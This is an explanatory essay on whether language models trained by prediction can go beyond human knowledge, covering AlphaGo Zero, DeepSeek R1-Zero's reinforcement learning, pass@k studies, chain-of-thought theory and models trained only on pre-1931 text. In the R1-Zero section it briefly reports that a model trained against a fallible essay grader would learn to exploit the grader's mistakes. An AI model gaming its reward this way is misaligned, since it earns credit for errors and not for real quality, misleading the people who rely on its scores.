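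Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules. As *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) describes, it became its own teacher:

1. The network looks at a position, gives each move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. A search program uses these estimates to explore how the game might continue, and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess.
3. The program plays both sides of the game in this way until the rules determine a winner.
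4. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search chose and the winner of the game.

The better network then guides a better search, and the cycle repeats. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the original AlphaGo 100 games to 0, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017). It also played moves that people had not thought of.

AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, so the match is an imperfect comparison. But DeepMind trained the same kind of network on human games, and that network lost to the self-taught one even though it predicted professionals' moves better.

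*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) then extended the method to other games with a program called AlphaZero. Zhang and colleagues note that AlphaZero far surpassed Stockfish, whereas their own model, trained on players rated up to 1,000, would lose more games than it won against the easiest Stockfish level in their tests.

AlphaGo Zero's network also learned to predict moves and winners, so prediction alone doesn't limit a model to human skill. It was trained on moves improved by search and on the actual winners of games, and these targets got better as the network did, whereas the Lichess games stay at the level of the people who played them.

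### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, want to apply this lesson far beyond games. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), they accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but think it probably can't produce superhuman intelligence in many important fields. They argue that developers have used up, or soon will, most of the data good enough to improve a strong system. New theorems and scientific breakthroughs aren't in the data, because nobody has discovered them yet. And people who grade a system's answers can't reward a good idea they fail to recognise.

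Silver and Sutton argue that a system unable to test its ideas against the world will become an "echo chamber" of what people already believe. In their example, a system trained on human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past both views by testing them against the world.

Their alternative is an agent that acts over months or years and keeps learning from the results. Its rewards would come from measured consequences, such as a user's heart rate, a student's exam results or the strength of a new material. People could still supply some rewards by reporting a consequence, such as how a cake tastes, rather than guessing at it from the recipe. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue the idea.

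Their claim about breakthroughs seems too broad. A new theorem isn't in the training text, but it may follow from axioms that are, just as the capital of Mara's birthplace followed from known facts. The claim is much stronger for questions that only a measurement can answer. Reading can't show whether a new drug harms the liver if the existing evidence fits both answers.

The proposal also has a practical difficulty, because real consequences often arrive slowly. AlphaGo Zero could finish a game in moments with a definite winner, but a drug trial takes years. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that this would slow progress wherever learning depends on physical experiments, and that earlier reinforcement learning never extended from closed problems with a precise reward to the open-ended problems of ordinary life.

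### Does imitation lack a goal?

Sutton made a more radical criticism in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Patel. He said that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and that predicting tokens isn't a goal because it doesn't change the world. A language model learns what a person would say in a situation but not what would happen if the model said it, so it can't find out whether it was right.

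Sutton's description fits instruction tuning, where the loss covers only the responses, but it doesn't fully fit pretraining. A base model trained on a conversation predicts both sides, so it learns what people tend to say in reply. It also learns from many reports of what people did and what happened next. Sutton is right, though, that the model never sees the consequences of its own choices in either stage, and reports of other people's results don't reveal the flaws in those choices.

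Patel objected that developers can add a goal later, and pointed to models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad after reinforcement learning. Sutton accepted that such a model has a goal in some sense, but replied that mathematics is a special case because one can compute the consequences of an assumption. He said the empirical world "has to be learned". If that is right, language models could still go beyond human knowledge in mathematics, and his objection applies mainly to subjects that need new observations.

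The two also disagreed about how people learn. Sutton sees infants waving their hands and moving their eyes without an example to copy, and thinks that trial and error explains most human learning. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who studies how cultures accumulate knowledge. Nobody in the Arctic could work out alone how to find a seal, kill it and prepare it safely, so each generation has to copy the last before it can make improvements. Sutton agreed but called imitation a small addition to what people share with other animals. The addition seems to matter a lot for the abilities that people usually mean by general intelligence, such as science and engineering, though it may be small for learning in general.

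### Human data as a starting point

The most practical reply to Sutton is that a system can learn from reward only if it sometimes earns one. In Go this is easy, because every game has a winner even if both sides play at random. But suppose the task is to write a 20-token answer from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and only one answer is correct. A system choosing tokens at random would succeed about once in 10⁹⁴ attempts, so in practice it would never receive a useful signal. If a pretrained model is right 1 percent of the time, training can build on those successes.

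Silver and Sutton's own leading example, DeepMind's theorem-proving program AlphaProof, also learned first from people, using about 100,000 human proofs. It then generated 100 million more by working with a system that checks proofs, and reached medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. The human proofs it started with did not limit which proofs it could find.

Patel developed this reply in a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he compared human data to fossil fuels, which will run out but were not a dead end for civilisation. He also called imitation a kind of reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts for one token. That comparison goes too far, because in pretraining the next token stays the same whatever the model guesses. But his main point, that imitation can help a model learn from real results afterwards, doesn't depend on the comparison. Patel expects that if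 language models reach general intelligence first, the systems they build will follow Sutton's vision.

Sutton admits that starting from human knowledge needn't do harm in principle. But he objects that whenever researchers have started that way, they have become attached to that knowledge and lost to those who relied on learning and computing power alone. AlphaGo Zero is evidence for his view, since it showed that the human games AlphaGo was first trained on were unnecessary.

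Language models fit this history less easily. Silver and Sutton say that human data gave them a breadth that the game-playing programs never had. Patel relayed the philosopher Toby Ord's related point that MuZero, a later DeepMind system, had to train separately for each game. Sutton replied that its makers had never tried to build a single agent for all the games, and that the method is general. But so far nobody has used the method to build a system that learned from experience alone and can discuss law, write software and translate poetry. Sutton's claim that such a system would overtake language models is therefore still a forecast.

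## Reasoning models: what reinforcement learning adds to prediction

Developers now routinely use rewards to train pretrained models further, whereas Sutton proposes starting from experience alone. This reinforcement learning produces a reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in 2024 and disclosed little about its training. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and published the models, including the base model it started from, so researchers can examine the same system before and after reinforcement learning.

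### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. To turn it into R1-Zero, the company skipped instruction tuning, because it suspected that human examples of reasoning would narrow what the model could discover. Reinforcement learning then repeated four steps:

1. The model receives a problem whose answer a program can check, with an instruction to write its reasoning first and its answer second.
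2. It writes 16 separate attempts, each up to 32,768 tokens long (65,536 late in training).
3. The program gives each attempt a reward. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the correct one, and in programming it runs the code on test cases. It also rewards the requested layout, but ignores the content of the reasoning.
4. Training raises the probability of attempts that did better than the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest.

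The size of each change depends on how rare success is. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from an attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Ignoring the reward for layout, if 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it scores +3.87 and the others −0.26. The score applies to every token in the attempt, so a pointless detour in a successful solution also becomes more likely.

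DeepSeek updated the model 10,400 times, each time using 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, for a total of 5.3 million attempts. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, the share of problems the model solved in a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, which is above the average for human competitors. Using the most common answer from 16 attempts at each problem raised the share to 86.7 percent. During training, the model's attempts grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, though DeepSeek hadn't asked it to.

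R1-Zero still writes one token at a time, but this training rewards correct solutions rather than similarity to human text. A correct solution earns the full reward even if no person would have written it, and a perfect imitation of a student's mistake earns nothing. R1-Zero's reasoning often switched between Chinese and English partway through. Human solutions rarely do this, but the reward didn't penalize it.

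DeepSeek expects the method to work on any task that a program can score reliably. It considers training on tasks such as writing to be an open problem, because a model that grades essays can make mistakes, and the model being trained will learn to exploit them.

### What written steps make possible

A transformer runs each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. A network with 60 layers can do only about 60 rounds of calculation before it has to produce a token, however hard the question is. If it writes a token and reads it back, it gets another 60 rounds that can build on the earlier ones. A thousand tokens of reasoning allow up to 60,000 sequential rounds.

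Suppose someone shuffles five cups many times and then asks for their final order. This is easy for a person who writes down the new order after each shuffle, and hard for one who must give the answer at once. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a general result of this kind. It concerns transformers of fixed depth that store each number with a fixed number of bits:

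- Without written steps, they can solve only problems in the class AC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, where the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length n.
- With T written steps, they can solve any problem that such circuits with T gates can solve, whatever the circuits' depth. The list of numbers that represents each token needs to grow only in proportion to log n.

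A transformer can write down the output of one gate at each step and look it up when a later gate needs it. The cups puzzle lies outside AC⁰, but a transformer can solve it with a number of written steps proportional to the number of shuffles. In experiments on this puzzle and two other step-by-step tasks, shallow transformers learned the tasks with written steps, while transformers without them needed many layers or failed.

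Under looser assumptions about its arithmetic, a network that writes no intermediate steps is limited to a somewhat larger class of problems, TC⁰. The claim that some problems need written steps then depends on widely believed but unproven conjectures, as *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) acknowledges.

The number of steps matters too. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that, for an input of length n, a number of steps proportional to log n adds little to what a transformer can solve, while a number proportional to n adds a lot. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proved that increasing the number further keeps making new problems solvable. For any reasonable function r(n) that is at least n, and any ε above zero, some problems are solvable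 with about r(n)^(1+ε) steps but not with about r(n). For example, some problems can be solved with n^1.01 steps but not with any fixed multiple of n steps.

These theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. In the star puzzle, models that had to answer without written steps failed beyond a few nodes. When Xu and colleagues tested fine-tuned models on longer arms than those in training, most wrong answers were nodes on the correct arm. The models had started tracing the path back from the goal but hadn't reached the centre.

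The theorems also apply to a base model, since it writes tokens in the same way. Each prediction is a shallow calculation, but that doesn't show that a next-token predictor can't reason when it is allowed to write at length. However, human text often leaves out the steps that led to a conclusion, so pretraining gives the model limited practice in writing useful ones. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for whatever steps help it reach the answer.

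### One attempt or 256

R1-Zero's scores don't show whether DeepSeek-V3-Base was unable to solve the other AIME problems or solved them only rarely. To find out, researchers let a model try each problem many times. A measure called pass@k gives the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

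A model that usually fails a problem on a single attempt can still be almost certain to solve it at least once in many attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.02, pass@1 is 2 percent, but pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99.4 percent.

Training can raise one of these scores while lowering the other. In this invented example, a model gets much better at problem A and loses the ability to solve problem B.

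| | Chance on A | Chance on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for a user who needs one answer, but the base model solves more problems if the user can check 256 answers to each, for example with a program that checks formal proofs in research mathematics.

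In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared how models performed on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In a model the researchers trained themselves, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

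Lucky guesses could explain some of this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23 percent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on AIME problems it rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge. The sample is small, but the programming results showed the same pattern, and a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess.

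They also argued that the trained models' solutions were already among those the base model would write. On two AIME problems, the base model predicted those solutions as well as its own more typical ones. This evidence is weaker, because the measure averages over tokens. If every token in a 1,000-token solution has a probability of 0.9, the solution looks very predictable, but the model would write that exact text less than once in 10⁴⁵ attempts. Other wordings could express the same idea, and the average doesn't measure how often the model would write any of them.

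Other results support Yue and colleagues more strongly. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) cites work in which favouring a base model's most probable answers during sampling matched or beat reinforcement learning, without any further training. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that trained models had a large advantage on factual questions with up to 64 attempts, but that this advantage shrank as the number of attempts approached 256. The base models had apparently stored many of the facts but seldom produced them.

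### Evidence for new abilities

In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model if it continues for long enough. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe summarize this as the claim that prolonged training lets a model solve some problems that the base model couldn't solve even with extensive sampling. They tested the idea on an artificial task where they knew everything the model had seen in pretraining.

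The task is to shrink strings of letters by fixed rules. If "ae" may become "c" and "bc" may become "a", then "bae" shrinks to "bc" and then to "a". The model was pretrained only on single steps like these. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for reaching the right final letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, solving one step at a time took more tokens than the limit allowed, so the model could succeed only by combining several steps into one, such as turning "bae" directly into "a".

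At the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. During training, it first got better at single steps. It began to use valid shortcuts more often after about 5,000 updates, and after about 12,500 it used them more often than single steps.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a copy of the model by ordinary next-token prediction on its own successful attempts. This copy improved faster at first but then levelled off, and many of its shortcuts broke the rules. A successful attempt can contain a bad step, and next-token training teaches the model to repeat that step too. Reinforcement learning also uses the failed attempts, so a step that appears more often in them than in successful ones becomes less likely.

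A repeat of the experiment used Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, to simplify logical circuits. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long for the single-step method, with 16 attempts at each. Before this training, it rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 attempts at each. The trained model also used a kind of shortcut that training had never required, and applied it correctly in seven of nine cases.

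This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can give a model a method it didn't have in practice. But the hard problems are hard only because of the token limit. With more tokens, the starting models could probably have solved many of them one step at a time.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), a preprint that compares 20 released models with the models they started from, reports the same issue in ordinary mathematics scores. It splits each gain into three parts: finishing before the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. The last part added at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four sets of mathematics and physics problems. Yang rechecked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and the result held up for about five of them (3.5 percent).

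One of the 20 was ProRL v2, a successor to the ProRL model. At its usual token limit, it improved on physics only because it finished more often. This counts against the strongest reading of ProRL, though not decisively. Eight attempts are far fewer than Yue and colleagues allowed, and new methods might appear in tasks other than mathematics and physics. All 20 models also started from models that already wrote long reasoning, so much of what R1-Zero gained may have been in place before the comparison began.

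A result from document search looks more favourable but is hard to interpret. *KARL* (2026) reports that its trained model does better with two attempts than the starting model does with 16, and presents this as evidence of learning beyond what the starting model knew. But training could produce the same result by making the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. If training raised the chance of success on such a problem from 5 to 40 percent, two attempts would succeed 64 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for 16 attempts before training. Many more attempts are needed to tell the two explanations apart.

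### Training length and choice of problems

The studies disagree partly because they trained models for different lengths of time. One of the programming models that Yue and colleagues tested had trained for 832 updates, while the shortcuts in the string task took thousands of updates to appear. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually beat the base model. But pass@256 fell as their training run continued, so more training on the same problems may not help.

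The choice of problems probably matters more. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, each one's reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, at least one of the 16 succeeds 28 percent of the time. If the chance is 0.01 percent, this happens in only about one group in 600. Training therefore has the least effect on the problems that would reveal a new ability. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports that models fail to learn some problems even when an occasional attempt earns a reward.

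Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get around this limit on competition mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points across five models. The researchers then added solutions from a stronger model for 20 problems near the edge of each model's ability, chose training problems of suitable difficulty, and repeated the process three times. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models. However, the new ideas may have come from the stronger model's solutions, which the five models learned by next-token prediction.

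Training on easier problems first can also make hard problems learnable, without a teacher. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 10 percent of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in ten billion attempts, so rewarding only complete solutions will give it almost nothing to learn from. If shorter problems first raise its success on each step to 90 percent, it will solve the long one about 35 percent of the time. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning raised a model's chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts only when the training tasks were difficult but within reach and pretraining had left room for improvement.

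A useful test of whether a base model already has an ability is whether it would succeed in a practical number of attempts. Giving the right solution a probability above zero, as the base model in the ten-step example did, is not enough, because a language model gives some probability to every possible text. If it were enough, the untrained network of AlphaGo Zero could already play champion-level Go. By the practical test, current reinforcement learning on mathematics mostly makes existing abilities reliable, and the controlled experiments show that it can sometimes combine parts learned in pretraining into new abilities.

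### Traces of the original task

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues compared language models' quirks with people's back pain and love of fatty food, which come from a mismatch between how people live and what evolution shaped them for. Likewise, a system trained to predict web text should do better when the right answer is probable text, even in tasks where probability is irrelevant.

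Decoding a shift cipher is such a task. The cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so with a shift of one, "cat" becomes "dbu". The rule works equally well for any message, but the follow-up study, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), found that o1 decoded 92 percent of the most probable messages and only 47 percent of the least probable.

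Across four tasks, o1 also tended to write more tokens when the right answer was improbable. It often did better than earlier models, so reinforcement learning had reduced the effect without removing it. Some sensitivity to probability is reasonable. A person who misreads one letter and gets "the cbt sat" will correct it to "cat", but can't correct a random string this way. But a system that followed the rule reliably wouldn't need such corrections. Models have improved greatly since o1, so the 47 percent figure is not a good guide to what they can do in 2026.

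Newer experiments change the pretraining itself, which gives better evidence of cause and effect. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often their pretraining sequences contained several shrinking steps in a row. When these sequences of steps were rare, reinforcement learning never reliably produced shortcuts. Adding more nonconsecutive shrinking steps didn't help, so it mattered that pretraining showed them as a connected procedure. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* reports that reinforcement learning carried a skill over to rare contexts only if pretraining had included at least a little material from them.

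### Crediting prediction

The reward in R1-Zero's training carried very little information. A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit, so 5.3 million verdicts carry at most about two thirds of a megabyte. Most of the model's knowledge of mathematics must therefore come from pretraining. The small amount of information limits the facts a model can learn from the reward more than the skill it can gain, because a student can get much better at algebra by practising and learning only which answers were right. DeepSeek credits the base model with a large part of the result, writing that exposure to mathematics and code enabled the model to generate plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select.

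A reasoning model's success therefore can't show that prediction alone is enough, even though most of the model's knowledge came from prediction. Its failures don't show a limit of prediction either, since training on rewards may have introduced bad habits or made some of the base model's solutions rarer, an effect that Yue and colleagues observed.

Base models are a better test, but the training data of recent ones can include text written by other models. DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Rewards had shaped those models during post-training, so a base model that learns to predict their answers also learns indirectly from those rewards. To measure what predicting human text can achieve by itself, researchers need a model trained only on text written before post-trained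 models existed.

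## Models trained only on old text: can they reach later discoveries?

Several groups have trained language models only on text that people wrote before 1931, and in some cases before 1900. Researchers know what people discovered after those dates, so they can check whether a model makes any of the same discoveries on its own.

### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known experiment of this kind at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Developers would train a system on human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it came up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis would consider a system that succeeded to be AGI, which he defines as a system that "can exhibit all the cognitive abilities humans can", according to The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026). HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei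 DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026) reports him saying that current systems solve only existing problems and don't produce scientific hypotheses of this calibre.

In a second version of the test, the training text stops at 1901 and the model must come up with what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity and his explanation of the photoelectric effect. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), an October article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, describes this version and also reports that Hassabis now expects AGI within two to three years.

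An ordinary model can't take either version of the test because its training data already contains the answers, a problem called contamination. Modern text is full of relativity, and telling a model to answer like a physicist in 1911 doesn't remove the theory from its weights. Deleting every page that mentions Einstein wouldn't be enough, since pages about black holes or satellite navigation also contain parts of the answer.

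### Disguising the discovery

A cheaper approach is to keep the modern model and hide which discovery the question is about. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) includes a small experiment of this kind with a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. The experiment used three episodes from the history of science and two constructed ones. Each episode offered two rival explanations, and the model had to pick the one that reinterpreted the existing theory. One episode compared Einstein's relativity with Hendrik Lorentz's theory, which kept the aether, a medium that physicists believed carried light waves.

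The model answered each question 12 times under each of three conditions. In the first, the episode kept its real names. In the second, the researchers replaced every name and symbol but kept the numbers showing how well each explanation fitted the data. In the third, they also removed those numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers; guessing would score 50%.

| Episode | Named | Disguised | Disguised, no figures |
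|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67 | 42 | 50 |
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100 | 50 | 42 |
| Two constructed episodes | 83 | 25 | 38 |
| All five | 87 | 48 | 53 |

The researchers conclude that in these episodes the model behaved as though it was recalling the answer rather than judging. Relativity was still recognisable in disguise because its formula contains the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2), which has the same form whatever letters are used, so it is an especially poor choice for a disguised test.

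The sample is very small. The 60 answers per condition are 12 repeats of the same five questions, and the researchers don't claim that the result extends further. The explanation also fits the constructed episodes badly. The model can't have read their history anywhere, yet meaningful names raised its score on them from 25 to 83 percent. The names must therefore also help in some other way, perhaps by indicating what kind of thing each symbol stands for.

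### A model from 1930

The remaining option is to train a new model on old text. The 13-billion-parameter model talkie was the largest of this kind when it appeared in April 2026. It was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, *Introducing talkie*, 2026). The text stops at the end of 1930 because later works are still under copyright in the United States.

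To test how well talkie could predict later events, the researchers measured its average surprise, in bits per byte of text, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from The New York Times. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is roughly as expected, but the measure reflects vocabulary as well as foresight. A sentence about a television broadcast would produce high surprise partly because the word "television" was rare in talkie's training text, even if the model could have predicted that such a device was coming.

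Another test measured whether models like talkie could learn to program. Nobody had built a digital computer by 1930, so the models had to learn Python from a few example functions placed in their input. They had 100 attempts at each problem in a standard programming test. They solved far fewer problems than models of the same design trained on web text, which includes a lot of code, but their results improved slowly and steadily with model size.

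All the correct programs were single lines, such as one that adds two numbers, or small edits of the examples. In the most impressive case, the model was given a function that shifts every letter of a message five places forward and had to write one that undoes it. It copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues write that this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but with 100 attempts the model could also have succeeded by luck. A model that made this change in only 3 percent of its attempts would succeed at least once 95 percent of the time. Even so, a system that only recombined memorized phrases couldn't have written working code in a kind of language that didn't exist when its training text ended.

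The researchers also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on web text. The twin did better on standard tests. Removing the questions that a person in 1930 couldn't have answered roughly halved the gap, and the two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and numeracy. So a base model doesn't need the web, or text written by other models, to acquire these skills.

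Some of the remaining gap probably comes from transcription errors. In a controlled comparison, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. Newer transcription programs make fewer mistakes, but they sometimes insert modern facts into old pages, which would ruin the experiment.

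### How the present gets in

When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed some of his New Deal laws, although he was first elected in 1932, after the cutoff for its training text. The announcement attributes this answer to the 13-billion-parameter model in one place and to an earlier, smaller version in another. The larger model can also give some correct details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such information can enter the training data through modern documents with the wrong date, or through introductions and footnotes that editors added to old books.

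Turning the base model into a chatbot exposes it to more modern influence. Levine and colleagues took their first examples of good responses from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Claude models to grade talkie's answers and hold conversations with it. After this kind of training, the smaller version began to write in the numbered lists typical of modern websites. The base model is therefore better for testing what a model can learn from old text.

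Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to control leaks more strictly. Their TypewriterLM has 7.2 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. For instruction tuning, the model's responses could contain only words from an old source passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this".

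Several historical models were tested on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Their surprisal, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, rose around their training cutoffs but stayed about the same throughout for a modern Llama model. The models were also asked to explain events and give the year. One chat version of TypewriterLM answered fully and correctly for one of 1,168 events after its cutoff.

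That is weaker evidence against leakage than it looks, because the same version fully answered only 6.2 percent of the questions about events before its cutoff, most of which its training text had probably covered. If it recalled leaked events at the same rate, one correct answer would suggest that more than 1 percent of the later events had leaked. Luo and colleagues themselves point out that a model's failure to recall later events means little unless it can recall earlier ones.

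They traced two leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to an error in how libraries record dates. The catalogue entry for a journal can give the year of its first volume, so a volume from the 1960s can be misdated to the 1890s. This matters for the Einstein test because later volumes of a physics journal founded in the nineteenth century could discuss relativity but be catalogued under an old date. A few such pages would have little effect on a test of historical knowledge, but they could invalidate a claim that the model rediscovered relativity.

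### Too small to be Einstein

Luo and colleagues also compared historical and modern models on school science questions and on a common-sense test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They suspected that modern wording put the historical models at a disadvantage, so they rewrote some of the scenes in older English, for example changing "baking cookies" to "baking biscuits at the hearth". The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score about 25.

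| Model | Text up to | Parameters | School science | Common sense, modern wording | Common sense, old wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37 | 32 | 36 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43 | 36 | 40 |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 56 | 51 | 52 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 51 | 48 | 41 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77 | 66 | 54 |

When the questions use old wording, talkie nearly matches Qwen3-4B on common sense, so part of its apparent weakness comes from the modern English in the tests. But GPT-1900 gets almost two thirds of the easier school science questions wrong, and those are elementary. Nobody would expect a person who failed such a test to discover general relativity. If any of these models failed to discover it, that would be very little evidence about whether next-token prediction could ever do so.

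Levine and colleagues planned to release a model at the level of GPT-3 in summer 2026. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the first version of ChatGPT. That is a small fraction of the 36 trillion tokens Alibaba used for Qwen3, and the supply of old text is fixed. The text is also mostly in English, while Einstein and many of his colleagues published in German.

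A shortage of old text only partly excuses a model's failure to reach later discoveries, because Einstein had read far less than TypewriterLM. If a model needs far more old text than exists, it may learn less efficiently from reading than people do, and Hassabis's test would then measure learning efficiency as well as originality.

### Physics prompts for GPT-1900

Michael Hla trained GPT-1900 on 22 billion tokens from before 1900 and prompted it about physics, hoping it would reach ideas from after its cutoff. He also trained it further with a modern model judging its answers. Hla reported "glimpses of intuition" but had doubts about what they showed.

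There are good reasons for doubt. The judge was trained on text that includes Einstein's work, so it can recognise the answers that turned out to be right. Suppose a model produces 16 explanations of an experiment and cannot rank them. If the judge rewards the one closest to modern physics, it supplies all 4 bits of information needed to single out that explanation. After enough rounds, the model will favour modern answers without having found a reason for them. Luo and colleagues note that GPT-1900's instruction tuning also used responses that modern models had written freely.

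The prompts can give away even more of the answer than the judge. A physicist in 1900 had many puzzling measurements to choose from and didn't know which of them would overturn a theory. If the prompt's writer describes the right experiment and asks what it implies, the writer has already made that choice for the model. Likewise, a prompt about a person in a sealed lift accelerating through empty space, with a question about how this differs from standing on Earth, would contain most of the insight that led Einstein to general relativity.

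A fairer test would give the model a large, unselected set of the physics problems of its time, use only the base model, and bring in a modern judge only after the model had given its final answer. It would also limit the number of answers, because if a model writes a million theories and a physicist recognises relativity among them, the physicist has contributed much of the discovery.

### The jump to new axioms

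Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that larger models of the same kind would fail too. He divides scientific reasoning into three kinds. Induction finds a general rule in many observations, such as that all stones fall at the same rate. Deduction works out what follows from a rule, such as when a particular stone will land. Abduction proposes a new explanation for a puzzling fact. Zahavy thinks language models are good at induction and rapidly improving at deduction, but "structurally incapable" of the abductive jump to new axioms.

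His argument that induction isn't enough starts with physics before 1915. Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate, and its only known failure was that Mercury's orbit turned slightly faster than the theory predicted. Astronomers attributed this to an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan. The discrepancy was 43 seconds of arc per century, during which Mercury travels about 415 times around the Sun. A predictor using Newton's law would therefore misjudge the planet's total motion by less than one part in ten million. Correcting that error would barely lower the training loss, just as correctly predicting the culprit's name in the detective novel would barely lower it.

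This shows that training has little to guide it towards general relativity, but it doesn't show that the evidence was missing. Einstein's theory gives the right orbit for Mercury without an extra planet, so Solomonoff's ideal predictor would favour it once the measurements were good enough. The difficulty is finding the theory. Zahavy himself notes that Einstein's route became more complicated before it became simpler, and that a system looking for the shortest description at each step might add Vulcan instead.

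Other theories were based on even less data. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* describes four parts of the Standard Model, the current theory of particles, that physicists introduced to repair the theory rather than to explain a measurement. For instance, they proposed the charm quark so that certain reactions would cancel out, and experiments later confirmed it.

Zahavy concedes that a modern language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but rejected them, because they wrongly thought the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. Einstein needed two more years to recover from the mistake. Zahavy thinks current systems could in principle find such mistakes by dropping one assumption after another.

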